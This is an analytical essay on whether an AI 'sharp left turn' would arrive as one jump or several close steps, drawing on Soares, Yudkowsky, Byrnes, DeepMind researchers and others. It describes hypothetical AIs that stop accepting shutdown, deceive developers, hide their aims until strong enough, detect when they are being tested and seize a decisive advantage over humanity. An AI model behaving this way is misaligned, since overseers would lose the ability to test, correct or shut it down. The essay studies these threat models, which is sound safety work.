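# Would a sharp left turn in AI come as one jump or as several steps close together?

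## The sharp left turn and what counts as a jump

A sharp left turn is a hypothesised point in the development of an AI system at which its capabilities generalise far beyond its training while its alignment does not. Capabilities are what a system can do when it tries, as opposed to what it tends to do. Alignment is the degree to which the system pursues what its developers or users intend. To generalise is to keep working in situations unlike those in training, as when a program trained only on two-digit sums also gets ten-digit sums right.

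The phrase "sharp left turn" comes from *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) by Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studies the risks of superhuman AI. The usual definition doesn't require a sudden change, though many readers take the phrase that way. The AI Alignment Forum's entry *Sharp Left Turn* describes only an AI whose capabilities spread across many domains as it trains, while the alignment that held at earlier stages does not. Whether this would happen in one jump, in several steps close together or in a fast but continuous climb is a separate question. It matters in practice mostly because it bears on whether there would be a warning, meaning a visible, survivable sign of the danger that comes early enough to act on.

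### Soares's claim

Soares expects that some team will eventually build an AI that generalises well enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without explicit training for its most skilled feats. Such a system could threaten the whole world almost single-handedly. Writers on AI risk call this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that an AI or group of AIs could disempower humanity if it tried. Soares also expects the same advance to reveal that the system's good behaviour was shallow.

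He illustrates this with an invented company, OpenMind. Its staff train AIs in many video games and simulated environments, and find that the AIs readily pursue whatever objective the staff describe in English. They train the AIs to let certain characters remove them from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. They also drill them on moral dilemmas until the AIs answer them as well as any other kind of question. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. After the sharp left turn, the training that stopped the system from convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely still works in new domains, but the training that made it accept shutdown fails. The system starts to avoid shutdown and to deceive the staff where that helps.

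Soares argues that lessons about how to think accurately and usefully survive because very different training situations teach the same ones. Those lessons rest on a simple logical structure, just as arithmetic underlies many facts about bags of apples. Many paths of training therefore lead to the same way of thinking, which he compares to a well that systems slide into. He sees nothing of similar strength that would pull a system towards using its thinking for the goal its developers intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, makes the same argument in terms of error correction, in a passage that Steven Byrnes quotes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). Training corrects a false belief because the belief leads to wrong predictions, but a goal that matches the intended one on every test case and departs from it elsewhere produces no error for training to correct.

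Soares adds that growing ability undermines existing alignment. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so a system that reasons well enough will run into the conflict between its goal and its habit of accepting shutdown, and he expects it to stop accepting shutdown. His main analogy is human evolution, which selected people for reproduction but produced a species that invented condoms.

According to Byrnes, a system needs to generate ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them to get so far from its training. Doing all three produces new knowledge and new options, which take the system into situations its training never covered, even if nobody deploys it in an unusual setting.

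A sharp left turn does not require recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and the improved version does the same again. Soares says in a footnote that this is one way the turn could happen, but that he means something broader, "intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous". He points out that humans are far more capable than other animals even though they cannot redesign their own brains. The research feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that produces the next, better AI, could also cause a turn, but it is not part of the definition either.

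The asymmetry is contested. Byrnes also sets out the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities do. One reader of Soares's post asked why a system wouldn't become superhuman at science well before it pursued goals coherently. The reader granted that the two may share a deep structure, but replied that matter and energy do too, and it still takes an enormous amount of energy to make a human-sized pile of matter. If scientific skill and coherent goals arrived years apart, the turn would consist of at least two events.

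### What the threat model needs

Later in 2022, Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar and Mary Phuong, all then at the AI company DeepMind, broke the idea into separate claims and marked two of the claims as optional.

- Claim 1: capabilities generalise far. An AI system performs well in many new domains for which its developers neither optimised nor tuned it.
- Claim 1a (optional): capabilities in the different domains all generalise at the same time.
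- Claim 1b (optional): they do so in a discrete transition rather than continuously.
- Claim 2: alignment techniques that used to work fail during the transition, because the new system gets its abilities in a new way or has reached a qualitatively higher level.
- Claim 3: humans cannot prevent the transition or align the system through it. Either they fail to notice, because it is too fast or they are not paying attention, or they notice and do not make enough progress in time.

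Whether a sharp left turn would come as one jump or several depends on claims 1a and 1b. If both hold, every domain leaps together in a single jump. If the transitions are abrupt but come at different times in different domains, 1b holds for each domain but 1a fails, and there are several steps, perhaps with software first and biology some months later. If all domains rise together along an unbroken curve, 1a holds without 1b, and there may be no jump, however fast the climb. The two claims don't cover every case, because a system might also go through two or three abrupt transitions that each lift every domain part of the way, and 1b as worded allows only one.

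The four authors call these claims optional because they raise the risk without being necessary to it. With claim 3, for example, people could notice a problem and run out of time without any jump, because capabilities moved faster than alignment research.

A review of Soares's post, *Sharp Left Turn*, suggests that Claim 2 doesn't depend on a sudden break, although it looks more dependent on one because it is about techniques that fail *during* a transition. The review describes a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. Early on, the network is a loose collection of rules of thumb that together roughly pursue some goals. The parts that are better at achieving goals earn more reward, so the whole network comes to resemble them. It may become a coherent agent little by little or switch abruptly. Either way, training favours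 a more coherent agent, whether or not that agent keeps the old goals. If the review is right, alignment breaks for the same reason whether the change is gradual or sudden.

Soares does not insist on a jump. He and Yudkowsky answer "Probably" to the title question of *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But they say their argument does not depend on a takeoff, only on AIs continuing to get better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, quickly or slowly.

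Whether the turn comes as one jump or several steps affects how much researchers can learn in time. People who expect a jump often speak of a first critical try, the first time an alignment failure would be unrecoverable. If there is a single jump, the first system beyond it is also the first critical try, and everything researchers know comes from systems of a different kind. Several steps might let them learn from systems partway through the turn. This matters particularly for Soares's argument, because he admits that most of the advance evidence he expects is evidence people have already seen, so sceptics are liable to stay sceptical until it is too late. A small early turn that people survived would be new evidence. He can also imagine changing his mind if AIs passed certain capability thresholds and no turn followed, though he does not specify which thresholds.

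### A cliff and a steep slope

The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit gives "jump" a tighter meaning than "a lot of progress in a short time" by contrasting two graphs. One is a step function, which is 0 for every x below zero and 1 from there on. The other is a curve that climbs very steeply from 0 to 1, such as 1/(1 + e^(−kx)) with a large k. They look the same from a distance, but the step function goes straight from 0 to 1, while the curve passes through every value in between and rises from 10% to 90% of its height over an x-interval of about 4.4/k.

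Suppose, for illustration, that x counts factors of ten in training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) and that k is 20. Then the climb from 10% to 90% takes 0.22 of a factor of ten, or an increase in compute of about two thirds. A developer who gives each new model ten times the compute of the last would miss that stretch in nearly four cases out of five, and would see an incapable model followed by a capable one. A developer who also tested checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through its training) would have a good chance of finding the systems in between.

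So a jump is best defined practically, as a rise in capability with no usable intermediate systems between the level before and the level after. Asking whether the curve is mathematically continuous is of little use. Kulveit cares about continuity for much the same practical reason, since intermediate systems would give people more than one attempt at alignment.

Much depends on what "usable" means here. One reader asked Kulveit about a hard case in which somebody invents a new learning algorithm, trains it from nothing to the level of a preschooler in 24 hours, and takes it from there to superintelligence in the next 24. Every intermediate system exists, but only for a few minutes. Kulveit replied that a developer with sensible oversight could still stop the run around the human level. That is true only if somebody is watching at the time and recognises that level when the system reaches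 it. Otherwise nobody can make use of the intermediate systems, and it is fair to call the event a jump.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a similar allowance. It assumes that general capabilities will not make large jumps, but counts a sufficiently drastic acceleration as a jump because the implications would be similar. It also describes which sudden improvements would be tolerable. No single gain should take a model from completely incapable to reliably capable at a task. Such surprises should be rare enough that developers can deal with each one. They should also stay within a narrow ability, so that the system's other weaknesses still limit it. One jump across all domains would be too large and too broad. Several close steps might each be small enough but come too often, with the next arriving before anybody has dealt with the last.

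*continuous takeoff is a bad name* argues that whether progress is continuous doesn't determine whether people can predict it. The rounding function is discontinuous, but anyone can extrapolate it after a few data points because it goes up by one at regular intervals, whereas an S-shaped curve is continuous and notoriously hard to extrapolate before its midpoint. The essay proposes asking instead whether future progress will resemble past progress, and calling it "historical" if it does and "ahistorical" if it doesn't. This seems right for forecasting, but people also need intermediate systems to experiment on. A predictable jump would tell them when to expect danger without giving them any such systems, while a gradual rise that nobody predicted would at least provide some.

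### Which clock, and which quantity

Whether something is a jump also depends on what progress is measured against. This may be calendar time, training time within a single run, or the effort that goes into progress (computation, data and research labour). The same progress can be smooth on one measure and very abrupt on another. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes no large jumps relative to effort, but explicitly does not assume this for calendar time. It puts a significant chance on a large discontinuity in calendar time once AI does expert-level AI research. Progress would still count as smooth under the paper's assumption, because research effort would have jumped too.

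A growth model from the same plan illustrates the difference. It assumes that AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that the efficiency of AI software, A, grows at a rate proportional to A raised to some power. If that power is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. With a power of 2, chosen for simplicity, if the first doubling takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that three, so infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. Yet each doubling takes the same amount of research effort, so A grows exponentially when plotted against cumulative effort. The plan describes the model as highly simplistic, partly because real research also needs experiments.

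Measuring progress against training time can also hide a jump. Soares argued in 2018 that each system's learning curve may be quite ordinary, while some new system turns out to be on a far steeper curve than any before it and passes all of human knowledge in an afternoon. That system would improve continuously during training, but a record of the best AI in the world by date would show a jump. Conversely, if users discover a better way to prompt a model that is already on sale, its abilities rise overnight without any training.

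Calendar time is the natural measure of how much warning there would be, since laws, safety tests and human research all take calendar time. The DeepMind plan replies that if AIs also do much of the safety work, a leap in calendar time looks closer to trend when measured against the labour that goes into preparing for it. That helps only as long as the AIs doing the safety work are aligned, and after a sharp left turn they might not be.

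The quantity on the graph's vertical axis matters just as much. Yudkowsky and Soares use nuclear fission as an example of what they call a threshold effect. The behavior of a pile of uranium depends on its multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces, which rises smoothly as someone adds uranium. After a thousand generations, a burst of neutrons has almost died out if the factor is 0.99, but has grown about 21,000-fold if it is 1.01. The energy output therefore effectively jumps, even though the multiplication factor doesn't. In AI, a threshold would be a level at which a small further change in a system's make-up produces a large change in what it can do.

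AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of the history of technology that the research group last updated in 2020, builds this dependence into its method. It measures a discontinuity on a particular metric by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, arrived at once. If a record had been improving by 2 units a year and then improved by 220 at once, the discontinuity would be 110 years. The group found ten events worth more than a century of progress on at least one interesting metric, and 53 smaller or less robust ones. The same invention can break the trend on one metric but not on another.

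Researchers often measure a language model's capabilities either by counting correct answers or by tracking log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an answer. Log-likelihood can improve long before the model ever produces that answer. Neither metric measures alignment, and a sharp left turn involves both capabilities and alignment. Capabilities could climb smoothly while behaviour changed overnight, for instance because a system had concealed its aims until it was strong enough to act on them, so a smooth capability curve is less reassuring than it looks.

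### Three patterns

These definitions leave three possible patterns. In *one jump*, capabilities in most domains rise together to a dangerous level, with no usable system in between. In *several close steps*, capabilities go through several distinct rises separated by short periods. In *fast progress without jumps*, there is always a usable system slightly weaker than the best one, even if takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, lasts only a year or two.

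There is no exact boundary between one jump, several steps and gradual change. Two steps an hour apart are one jump for all practical purposes, and a hundred tiny steps are gradual change. Whether steps count as close together depends on how long people need after one step to find out what went wrong and fix it.

The one-jump view and the fast-progress view both have well-known defenders. People seldom describe their view as several close steps, so the case for it has to be assembled from what they say about thresholds. Much of it comes from Yudkowsky and Soares, who suggest that any of a dozen factors could turn out to be the missing piece, including long-term memory, continuous learning and the ability of AIs to build better AIs. They also write of critical moments, in the plural, that might come fast.

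The same passage also supports a single jump. They allow that human intelligence may have needed many factors at once, each of them good enough for the whole to work. In that case, little would change until the last factor was in place, and then abilities would improve greatly. Krakovna and her co-authors describe a similar mechanism for claim 1b, the discrete transition. A system's abilities improve steadily while one weak skill, the bottleneck, keeps the others from having their full effect. Their example is situational awareness. Once a system understands what it is and how its training works, it can use that knowledge in planning, and abilities it already had become much more effective. The change would come as one jump if every threshold had to be met before any of this improvement appeared, rather than as several steps in which each threshold brought its own improvement.

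*continuous takeoff is a bad name* describes something closer to a sequence. It models Yudkowsky's view as a series of large insights that arrive at random and at a low average rate, each of which leaves AI with very different capabilities. But at a low rate, the insights are unlikely to come close together. If they came once every five years on average, and independently of one another, the chance that the next would follow within a year is only about 18%. Anyone who expects several steps close together therefore needs to explain why one would lead to the next, and the obvious candidate is the research feedback loop.

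## The case for a single decisive jump

A single jump requires one change that improves AI's abilities in most domains at once, by enough to take AI from a harmless level to a dangerous one. It doesn't require one step to set off the next. People who expect such a jump have several ideas about what that change might be, and most of these ideas don't depend on the others.

### A common core of intelligence

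Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of this argument in 2022, in a long list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Like Soares, he thinks that good thinking rests on a fairly simple structure, and that this is why general intelligence exists rather than just a collection of unrelated tricks. In his view, humans could walk on the Moon without having evolved to do so because the abilities that evolution did favour drew on the same structure. He also argues that nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones, because every method that works for red cars works for blue ones too.

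Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, finds this unsurprising because he thinks the sciences rely on overlapping skills. A machine that can multiply two-digit and four-digit numbers can probably multiply three-digit numbers, and it is easier to teach somebody to find their way around physical places in general than everywhere except parking garages. Similarly, physicists, chemists and biologists all form hypotheses, notice anomalies and work out which experiment would be most informative, and the human brain has no special machinery for any of these sciences. Bensinger would find it very odd if an AI became an excellent physicist but stayed hopeless at chemistry however many textbooks it read.

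If that is right, abilities in different domains should rise together, because they all draw on the same core. Yudkowsky expects alignment problems to appear together for a similar reason. A fast gain in capability would undermine, at about the same time, many of the conditions that alignment relies on. Developers might have managed the resulting problems if they had come one by one.

But a common core only explains why abilities in different domains would improve together, not why they would improve abruptly. Bensinger's explanation for the abruptness is that general AI is an invention, and inventions start working at a particular time. That is true, but most inventions work badly at first. The Wright brothers' aeroplane stayed up for 12 seconds on its first flight in 1903, and nobody flew nonstop across the Atlantic until 1919. The invention of general AI would count as a decisive jump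 only if the first working version were already dangerous, or became dangerous before anyone could learn much from it.

### One weak skill that holds back the rest

The bottleneck mechanism that Krakovna and her co-authors describe requires only one missing skill, such as situational awareness, not a core that appears suddenly.

A model might know a great deal about computer security, persuasion, and how companies train AI models and test them before release, without connecting any of this with itself. If it then recognised that it was one of those models, it could work out when its developers were likely to be testing it and which behaviour would lead them to retrain it, even though it had learned nothing more about security or persuasion.

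The four authors compare this to few-shot prompting, in which a user includes a few worked examples in a request and the model then manages a task that had seemed beyond it. The model already had the ability after training, and the right input brought it out. They point out that alignment methods that adjust the model during training would be irrelevant here, because the change happens without any training. They also imagine an input that teaches a model a faster way of thinking, so that the same amount of computation produces a week's worth of thought instead of a day's.

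A toy model illustrates when a shared bottleneck would produce a jump. Suppose a system's performance in each domain is the lower of two scores, its skill in that domain and a bottleneck skill that all domains share. If the domain skills are 60, 70 and 80 and the bottleneck skill is 20, performance is 20 everywhere. If the bottleneck skill then jumps to 90, performance jumps to 60, 70 and 80, and anyone who had looked only at overall performance would have had no warning. If the bottleneck skill instead rises by 5 points a month, performance in each domain rises at the same rate until it reaches the domain skill, which takes eight months in the weakest domain and a year in the strongest.

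If one missing skill holds back many others, gaining it raises them all, but the rise is abrupt only if the missing skill itself arrives abruptly. Situational awareness probably comes in degrees. A model can know that it is an AI without knowing which company made it, and can know that without reliably telling a test from real use. But a single document explaining the model's circumstances could supply much of the missing knowledge at once. In the toy model, the jump also has a ceiling, because releasing a skill can't raise it above the level it had already reached. A jump to far beyond human ability would require superhuman skills that were already present but unused.

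### A new system on a steeper curve

An abrupt change could also come from the kind of new, faster-learning system that Soares described in 2018. His main example was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. DeepMind had redesigned its earlier program, AlphaGo, rather than just training it a little more, and the new system learned much faster. Yudkowsky notes that after about a day of self-play, AlphaZero had surpassed everything people had worked out about Go.

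For Soares, the key disagreement is whether most of the improvement in early general AI will come from existing systems moving up their curves or from new systems that start on steeper ones. Yudkowsky adds that the difference will be hard to see in hindsight. Somebody may later draw a smooth trend through the arrival of general AI, perhaps by fitting it to the last three years of data, but that doesn't mean anyone could have used the trend beforehand. In his view, the Wright brothers' aeroplane simply flew one day, and people could make it part of a grand story about transport only afterwards.

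This is a better argument for a jump than the one from a common core, because it is specific about where the gap would be, between one design and the next. It also explains how smooth progress in existing systems could mislead. But progress in Go was somewhat less abrupt than the example suggests. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Around the following New Year, a stronger version called Master won all 60 of its online games against leading players. DeepMind didn't publish the first version that learned without any human games until October 2017, so anyone who followed the subject had more than a year before then to study superhuman or nearly superhuman programs. Kulveit also observes that the leap looks much smaller when plotted against the effort spent on learning rather than the date. He doubts that a change of design is very different in kind from more training or a larger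 model.

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander treats the history of AI as a family tree and asks where general AI would branch off. The tree runs from neural networks in the 1950s through modern deep learning around 2010 and the transformer (the design behind today's language models) in 2017 to models that reason at length before they answer, which arrived in 2024. General AI will very likely use neural networks, because the human brain is one, and probably deep learning as well. If it branches off late, much of what researchers know about current systems would carry over. But a close relative of current systems could still improve faster than they do, as AlphaZero did compared with its close relative AlphaGo.

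### Learning that builds on itself

Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, gives the most detailed account of what such a system would do differently. He writes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that if you lock a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper, they come out knowing more mathematics. They get no new data, but they generate ideas, select the ones that hold up and build further ideas on those. AlphaZero could do the same in chess because its built-in rules determined with certainty who had won. In mathematics, a proof checker (a program that verifies each step of a formal proof) can serve the same purpose.

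But people built up mathematics without proof checkers. Byrnes credits what he calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else, which improves with practice. It also works in law, economics and military strategy, where no program can check the answer. He accepts that language models have some discernment and often catch their own mistakes. But he thought they lacked a way to make the selection last. A model that spots an error can drop the idea for the rest of the conversation, but its permanent knowledge doesn't change, whereas a person changes their mind for good and scientists in a healthy field correct their textbooks.

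Like Soares, Byrnes separates this from the research feedback loop, since people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with basically the same brains.

He wrote this in early 2025 and added that AI had not yet proved any long-standing conjecture by itself. That remark is now out of date. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, reported that an internal version of OpenAI's Astra model had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, each for less than $2,000. The main result on each problem had seen no progress for at least a decade. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), from the AI evaluation group METR, also found a sharp rise in reports of software vulnerabilities. Most of the extra reports in the software projects cURL and OpenSSL are credited to AI, but in the large databases, reports credited to AI make up only a small part of the rise.

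AIs clearly do more than repeat what people already know. But these results are weaker evidence about Byrnes's main claim, because both fields have an easy outside check. A proof either passes or fails, and so does an attack on a piece of software. The ability he says AIs lack would matter most where no such check exists. Still, the more AIs discover by other means before a new way of learning arrives, the less that new way can add in one jump.

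### How sudden Byrnes expects it to be

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Byrnes bet on a fairly gradual transition of perhaps a couple of years, which he expects people to squander, though he allowed that one training run with a better method might produce the whole change. In the longer *Foom & Doom 1*, published later that year, he guesses that a new kind of AI, built on principles like those of the human brain, would need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from its first impressive results to superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models make the same climb, puts the figure in the millions. In calendar time, Byrnes allows between zero and two years. At the low end, a single training run would produce both the first impressive results and superintelligence, perhaps within the same week.

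Byrnes has several reasons for expecting so little time in between. Language models become useful quickly by imitating human text, whereas a brain-like system would have to learn from nothing, as AlphaZero did. He thinks that whatever gets it to human-level understanding will also take it past that level with little extra work. He expects it to need very little computation, perhaps a single gaming graphics card, so a full training run might take a couple of weeks. And because language models are already so good, few people would notice the new system until it could do things they can't, by which time it would be close to superintelligence.

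That last reason is especially important to the question of jumps because it explains how intermediate systems could exist and still be of no practical use. Customers would have no reason to buy them, and governments no reason to worry about them. Researchers who recognized what these systems were could still experiment on them, so the jump would be smaller for alignment researchers than for everyone else.

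Byrnes also challenges people who expect smooth progress to name something that would slow the new systems down after they become impressive but before they become superintelligent, even with hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of anything. One commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* replied that a simple core of intelligence could still take a long time to turn into working algorithms. This objection seems fair, and people are bad at listing obstacles in a technology that doesn't exist yet. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rather rare in technologies with so much money at stake, though he offers a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

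Other prominent researchers share his doubts about language models, though not necessarily his timetable. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, as saying that larger language models alone won't reach human level. The article also finds little hard evidence that making them larger will stop working soon.

Byrnes has changed his wording since 2025 but not his forecast. In early 2026, in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, he stopped using the word "plateau" for language models, because chess engines haven't plateaued either and just keep getting better at chess. He now says language models will never match a human brain in some respects. That is harder to test than a plateau, which would show up in benchmarks. He still expected the new kind of AI to go from obscurity to superintelligence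 within a year or two, or less. It wouldn't have to improve itself, since developers could run a human-level system faster and make a million copies that work together. In December, *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026) described his main threat model as the same one he has had since 2019.

### Chimpanzees and humans

Nearly everyone who expects a jump appeals to human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees have similar anatomy, and their brains have much the same parts, though the human brain is three to four times larger. Yet humans have built nuclear reactors, while chimpanzees use sticks to fish for termites. Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, calls the argument intuitively compelling. As he describes it, humans became far more capable within a few million years of splitting from chimpanzees, which is very fast compared with what came before, so AI might speed up in the same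 way.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects a gradual takeoff, argued in an influential reply that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy gains in those abilities went unused until selection began to favour them. AI companies, he argued, are less likely to miss such gains because they constantly work on useful abilities. Ngo criticises this reply but says that writing the criticism moved him only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

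Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that the human leap had one cause, which has no counterpart in AI. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. In most species, nearly all of that learning is lost when the animal dies. Humans began to pass some of it on through culture, and even if only one part in 10,000 survived, culture would move about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. Pope thinks this cultural transmission caused the leap, while individual brains improved smoothly throughout.

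AI developers waste far less than that. They already train their models on the accumulated writing of humanity, and they put most of their computation into a few large models rather than into millions of short-lived ones. They usually train each new model from scratch, but if each uses ten times the computation of the one before, all the earlier models together used only about 11% as much as the latest, so recovering all of it would gain far less than a factor of a billion. Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible, for instance through AIs that do AI research, but he expects it to be less abrupt than the human one.

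Byrnes answers in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* that Pope has explained only how ideas spread. He argues that spreading ideas without selecting them produces a flood of nonsense, such as the misleading AI-generated images in search results. He also denies that the human leap was a one-time event. He thinks a visitor who skipped forward another 100,000 years would find the change even more shocking than the last one, because people are still generating, selecting and accumulating ideas. He rejects Pope's suggestion that the need for new experimental data would hold AIs back much, because some scientists learn far more from each measurement than others, and published papers already contain a lot of useful data that nobody has analysed properly.

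I think both have a point.

Pope gives good reason not to expect AI progress to accelerate as much as human progress did, since AI lacks the largest known cause of that acceleration. Byrnes gives good reason to think AI may lack something else that humans have. But his answer also makes human history look less like a jump. If the same brain took 100,000 years to go from stone tools to farming to physics, and is still making progress, then human progress sped up over a long period. The brain also had intermediate forms. *Homo erectus*, whose brain was between a chimpanzee's and a modern human's in size, existed for well over a million years.

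Yudkowsky's own chronology has a similar gap. He places farming about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year takeoff and says human behaviour still hadn't broken away from reproduction by then. The break came much later, during a fast burst of technology that included contraception. General intelligence therefore appeared tens of thousands of years before its most visible alignment failure.

Byrnes uses a story to show why the change can still look like a jump. A demigod called Ev designs humans, tests them in Africa 100,000 years ago, and finds that they behave as she intended. She comes back in 2025 to find ice cream, video games and birth control. Ev sees one huge jump because she looked only twice. The comparison with chimpanzees is strong evidence that a modest change in design can eventually make a vast difference to results. Whether AI developers would see a sudden jump or gradual change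 depends on how fast their systems go through the equivalent of those 100,000 years and how often anyone checks on them.

### Three steps, or five

Byrnes has another argument, which applies even if progress comes in steps. An AI gains power partly by taking unused opportunities, such as profitable ideas or computers with poor security. Christiano hopes that weaker, well-aligned AIs will use these up first and leave little for a dangerous AI that arrives later. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes imagines a couple of years with AIs of middling ability, a couple more with AIs of genius level, and then superintelligence. He argues that at least one of those steps would open up enough new opportunities for the AI that took it to overpower everything that came before it, and that the same would be true if there were five steps.

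Capability has no agreed unit, but suppose the whole climb multiplies an AI's power by a million. With three steps, at least one must multiply it by 100 or more. With five, the largest must be at least about 16-fold, and with twenty it could be as small as a doubling. The argument is therefore strong for a handful of steps but weakens as the number grows, and it depends on how big a lead an AI needs for a decisive strategic advantage. The largest step might also come early, when a hundredfold gain only takes a system from useless to mildly useful and threatens nobody.

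If Byrnes is right that there would be a handful of steps, one of them could still be the decisive jump. The earlier steps would then help only if people learned something from them that applied to the decisive one. Byrnes doubts they would, because his best guess is that nobody will have put the new kind of AI to use before it reaches superintelligence.

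## The case for several steps in quick succession

Several steps would come close together only if AI still lacks several things that would each make it much more capable, and if each gain makes the next one come sooner.

### Several missing pieces

In the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that something might "click" once a lab supplies a missing piece such as better long-term memory, and that its AI could then pull ahead of the others. They don't assume that AI will pass the same thresholds humanity did. Language may have transformed early humans' lives, for example, but AIs have had some command of language from the start.

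They also suggest, by analogy with human and chimpanzee brains, that a model three or four times larger might be enough. But according to their own notes, OpenAI's language models grew from 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) in GPT-2 to an estimated 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. That is a 1,200-fold increase, equivalent to making a model 3.5 times larger between five and six times in a row. The models improved a great deal, but no takeoff followed. If a threshold remains, size alone probably won't get AI past it, which makes it more plausible that separate abilities are missing.

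Yudkowsky and Soares mention two past events that looked like jumps from outside, AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in 2016 and the language-model boom that began in 2022. Researchers can draw smooth graphs of the progress behind both, but each time AI abruptly became able to do something that mattered to people. These events are decent evidence for steps, but they were six years apart and came from different lines of research, so they are poor evidence that the steps would come in quick succession.

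### Thinking outside training

The DeepMind researchers who split the sharp left turn into separate claims list some more specific candidates. All of them involve useful thinking that happens outside training, while the network itself stays the same, just as human culture can advance without genetic change. Their list includes:

- Persistent memory. A model that keeps notes can build on what it learned in earlier tasks, and its knowledge may reach a critical point after which old alignment methods fail. Developers who withhold memory may not prevent this, because a model's outputs go out into the world and some of that information comes back in later inputs.
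- Learning how to learn. Training may find a general method of learning that replaces the model's collection of separate tricks, so that it picks up new subjects much faster.
- Longer chains of reasoning. The model gets more consecutive thinking done before it has to stop.
- Delegation. The model starts other agents and gives them parts of its task.

Memory, longer reasoning and delegation could arrive separately, because a developer can add any one of them to an existing model by giving it a place to store notes, more time to reason or permission to start copies of itself. Each also makes the others more useful. A model that can reason for a week benefits more from its notes than one that stops after a minute, and a hundred agents waste much of their work if they don't record what they find.

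Learning how to learn is the most likely of the four to lead to the others. A system that picked up new skills quickly could teach itself to take good notes and divide up work. The other three are less likely to lead to learning how to learn, since a model with poor judgement about what to remember will save useless notes. So there might be several steps if memory, longer reasoning and delegation came first, but a general learning method that came before them might produce something closer to the single jump that Byrnes fears.

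Some of these additions are already in use. The writer Benjamin Todd predicted in 2025 that four drivers of AI progress would keep working through 2028: training on large amounts of text, reinforcement learning, more thinking time per answer, and software that lets a model act as an agent. All four were still working in October 2026, according to Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Developers can therefore add longer reasoning and better agent software without immediately causing a takeoff. But several drivers improving together can also produce fairly smooth progress, because one may speed up in a year when another slows.

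### Why only the last step may be visible

Suppose a project succeeds only if an AI gets ten things right, such as making a plan, writing the code and noticing its own mistakes. The AI's chance of success is the product of its scores for the ten abilities. Seven scores are 0.9 and three are 0.05. Developers then raise the three weak scores to 0.9, one at a time.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the scores multiply. The table compares this with a case where only the lowest score counts, as in the single-bottleneck argument, and a case where the average counts because strong abilities can make up for weak ones.

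| What determines performance | At the start | One ability raised | Two raised | All three raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the scores | 0.00006 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Lowest score | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Average score | 0.645 | 0.73 | 0.815 | 0.9 |

When the scores multiply, each improvement makes success 18 times as likely. On a logarithmic scale, the three gains are the same size. On an ordinary scale from 0 to 1, the first two are barely visible and the third is a steep rise. If a developer let the AI try the project 100 times after each improvement, there would be about a 10% chance of seeing even one success after the first. The developer would expect about two successes after the second and about 35 after the third.

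People would probably call whichever of the three abilities came last the missing piece, even though the other two contributed just as much. A record of successful projects would show the three steps as one jump.

Whether systems at the middle steps are usable depends on how easily people can check their results. A 2% success rate is useful in mathematics if a proof checker can reject the failures, because 50 attempts will produce one good proof on average. The same rate is useless for business strategy, where nobody can tell the one good plan from the 49 bad ones. By the practical definition of a jump, the same three improvements could be several steps in mathematics and one jump in business.

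Multiplying the scores also overstates the damage done by one weak ability, because real agents can notice a failure, go back and try again. The more easily an AI can recover from its mistakes, the earlier its progress will show.

### Cascades and chain reactions

In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky offered some reasons why the improvements would come close together. His *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) describes a cascade as a series of different changes in which one leads to another. He guesses that human ancestors got better at modelling other minds, which helped them to model their own, which eventually made language possible. In his account, language then led to politics, which rewarded cleverness. Natural selection needn't have sped up for these changes to come quickly, because each one made another possible.

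Yudkowsky's example from recorded history is farming, which led to regular trade, then to records of debts, and then to writing. Farming also produced surpluses and cities, which let some people spend their whole lives on one subject. He thinks writing and specialisation did more for human thought than the extra population did. But this cascade took thousands of years, and he admits that it seems very difficult to predict which changes will start one.

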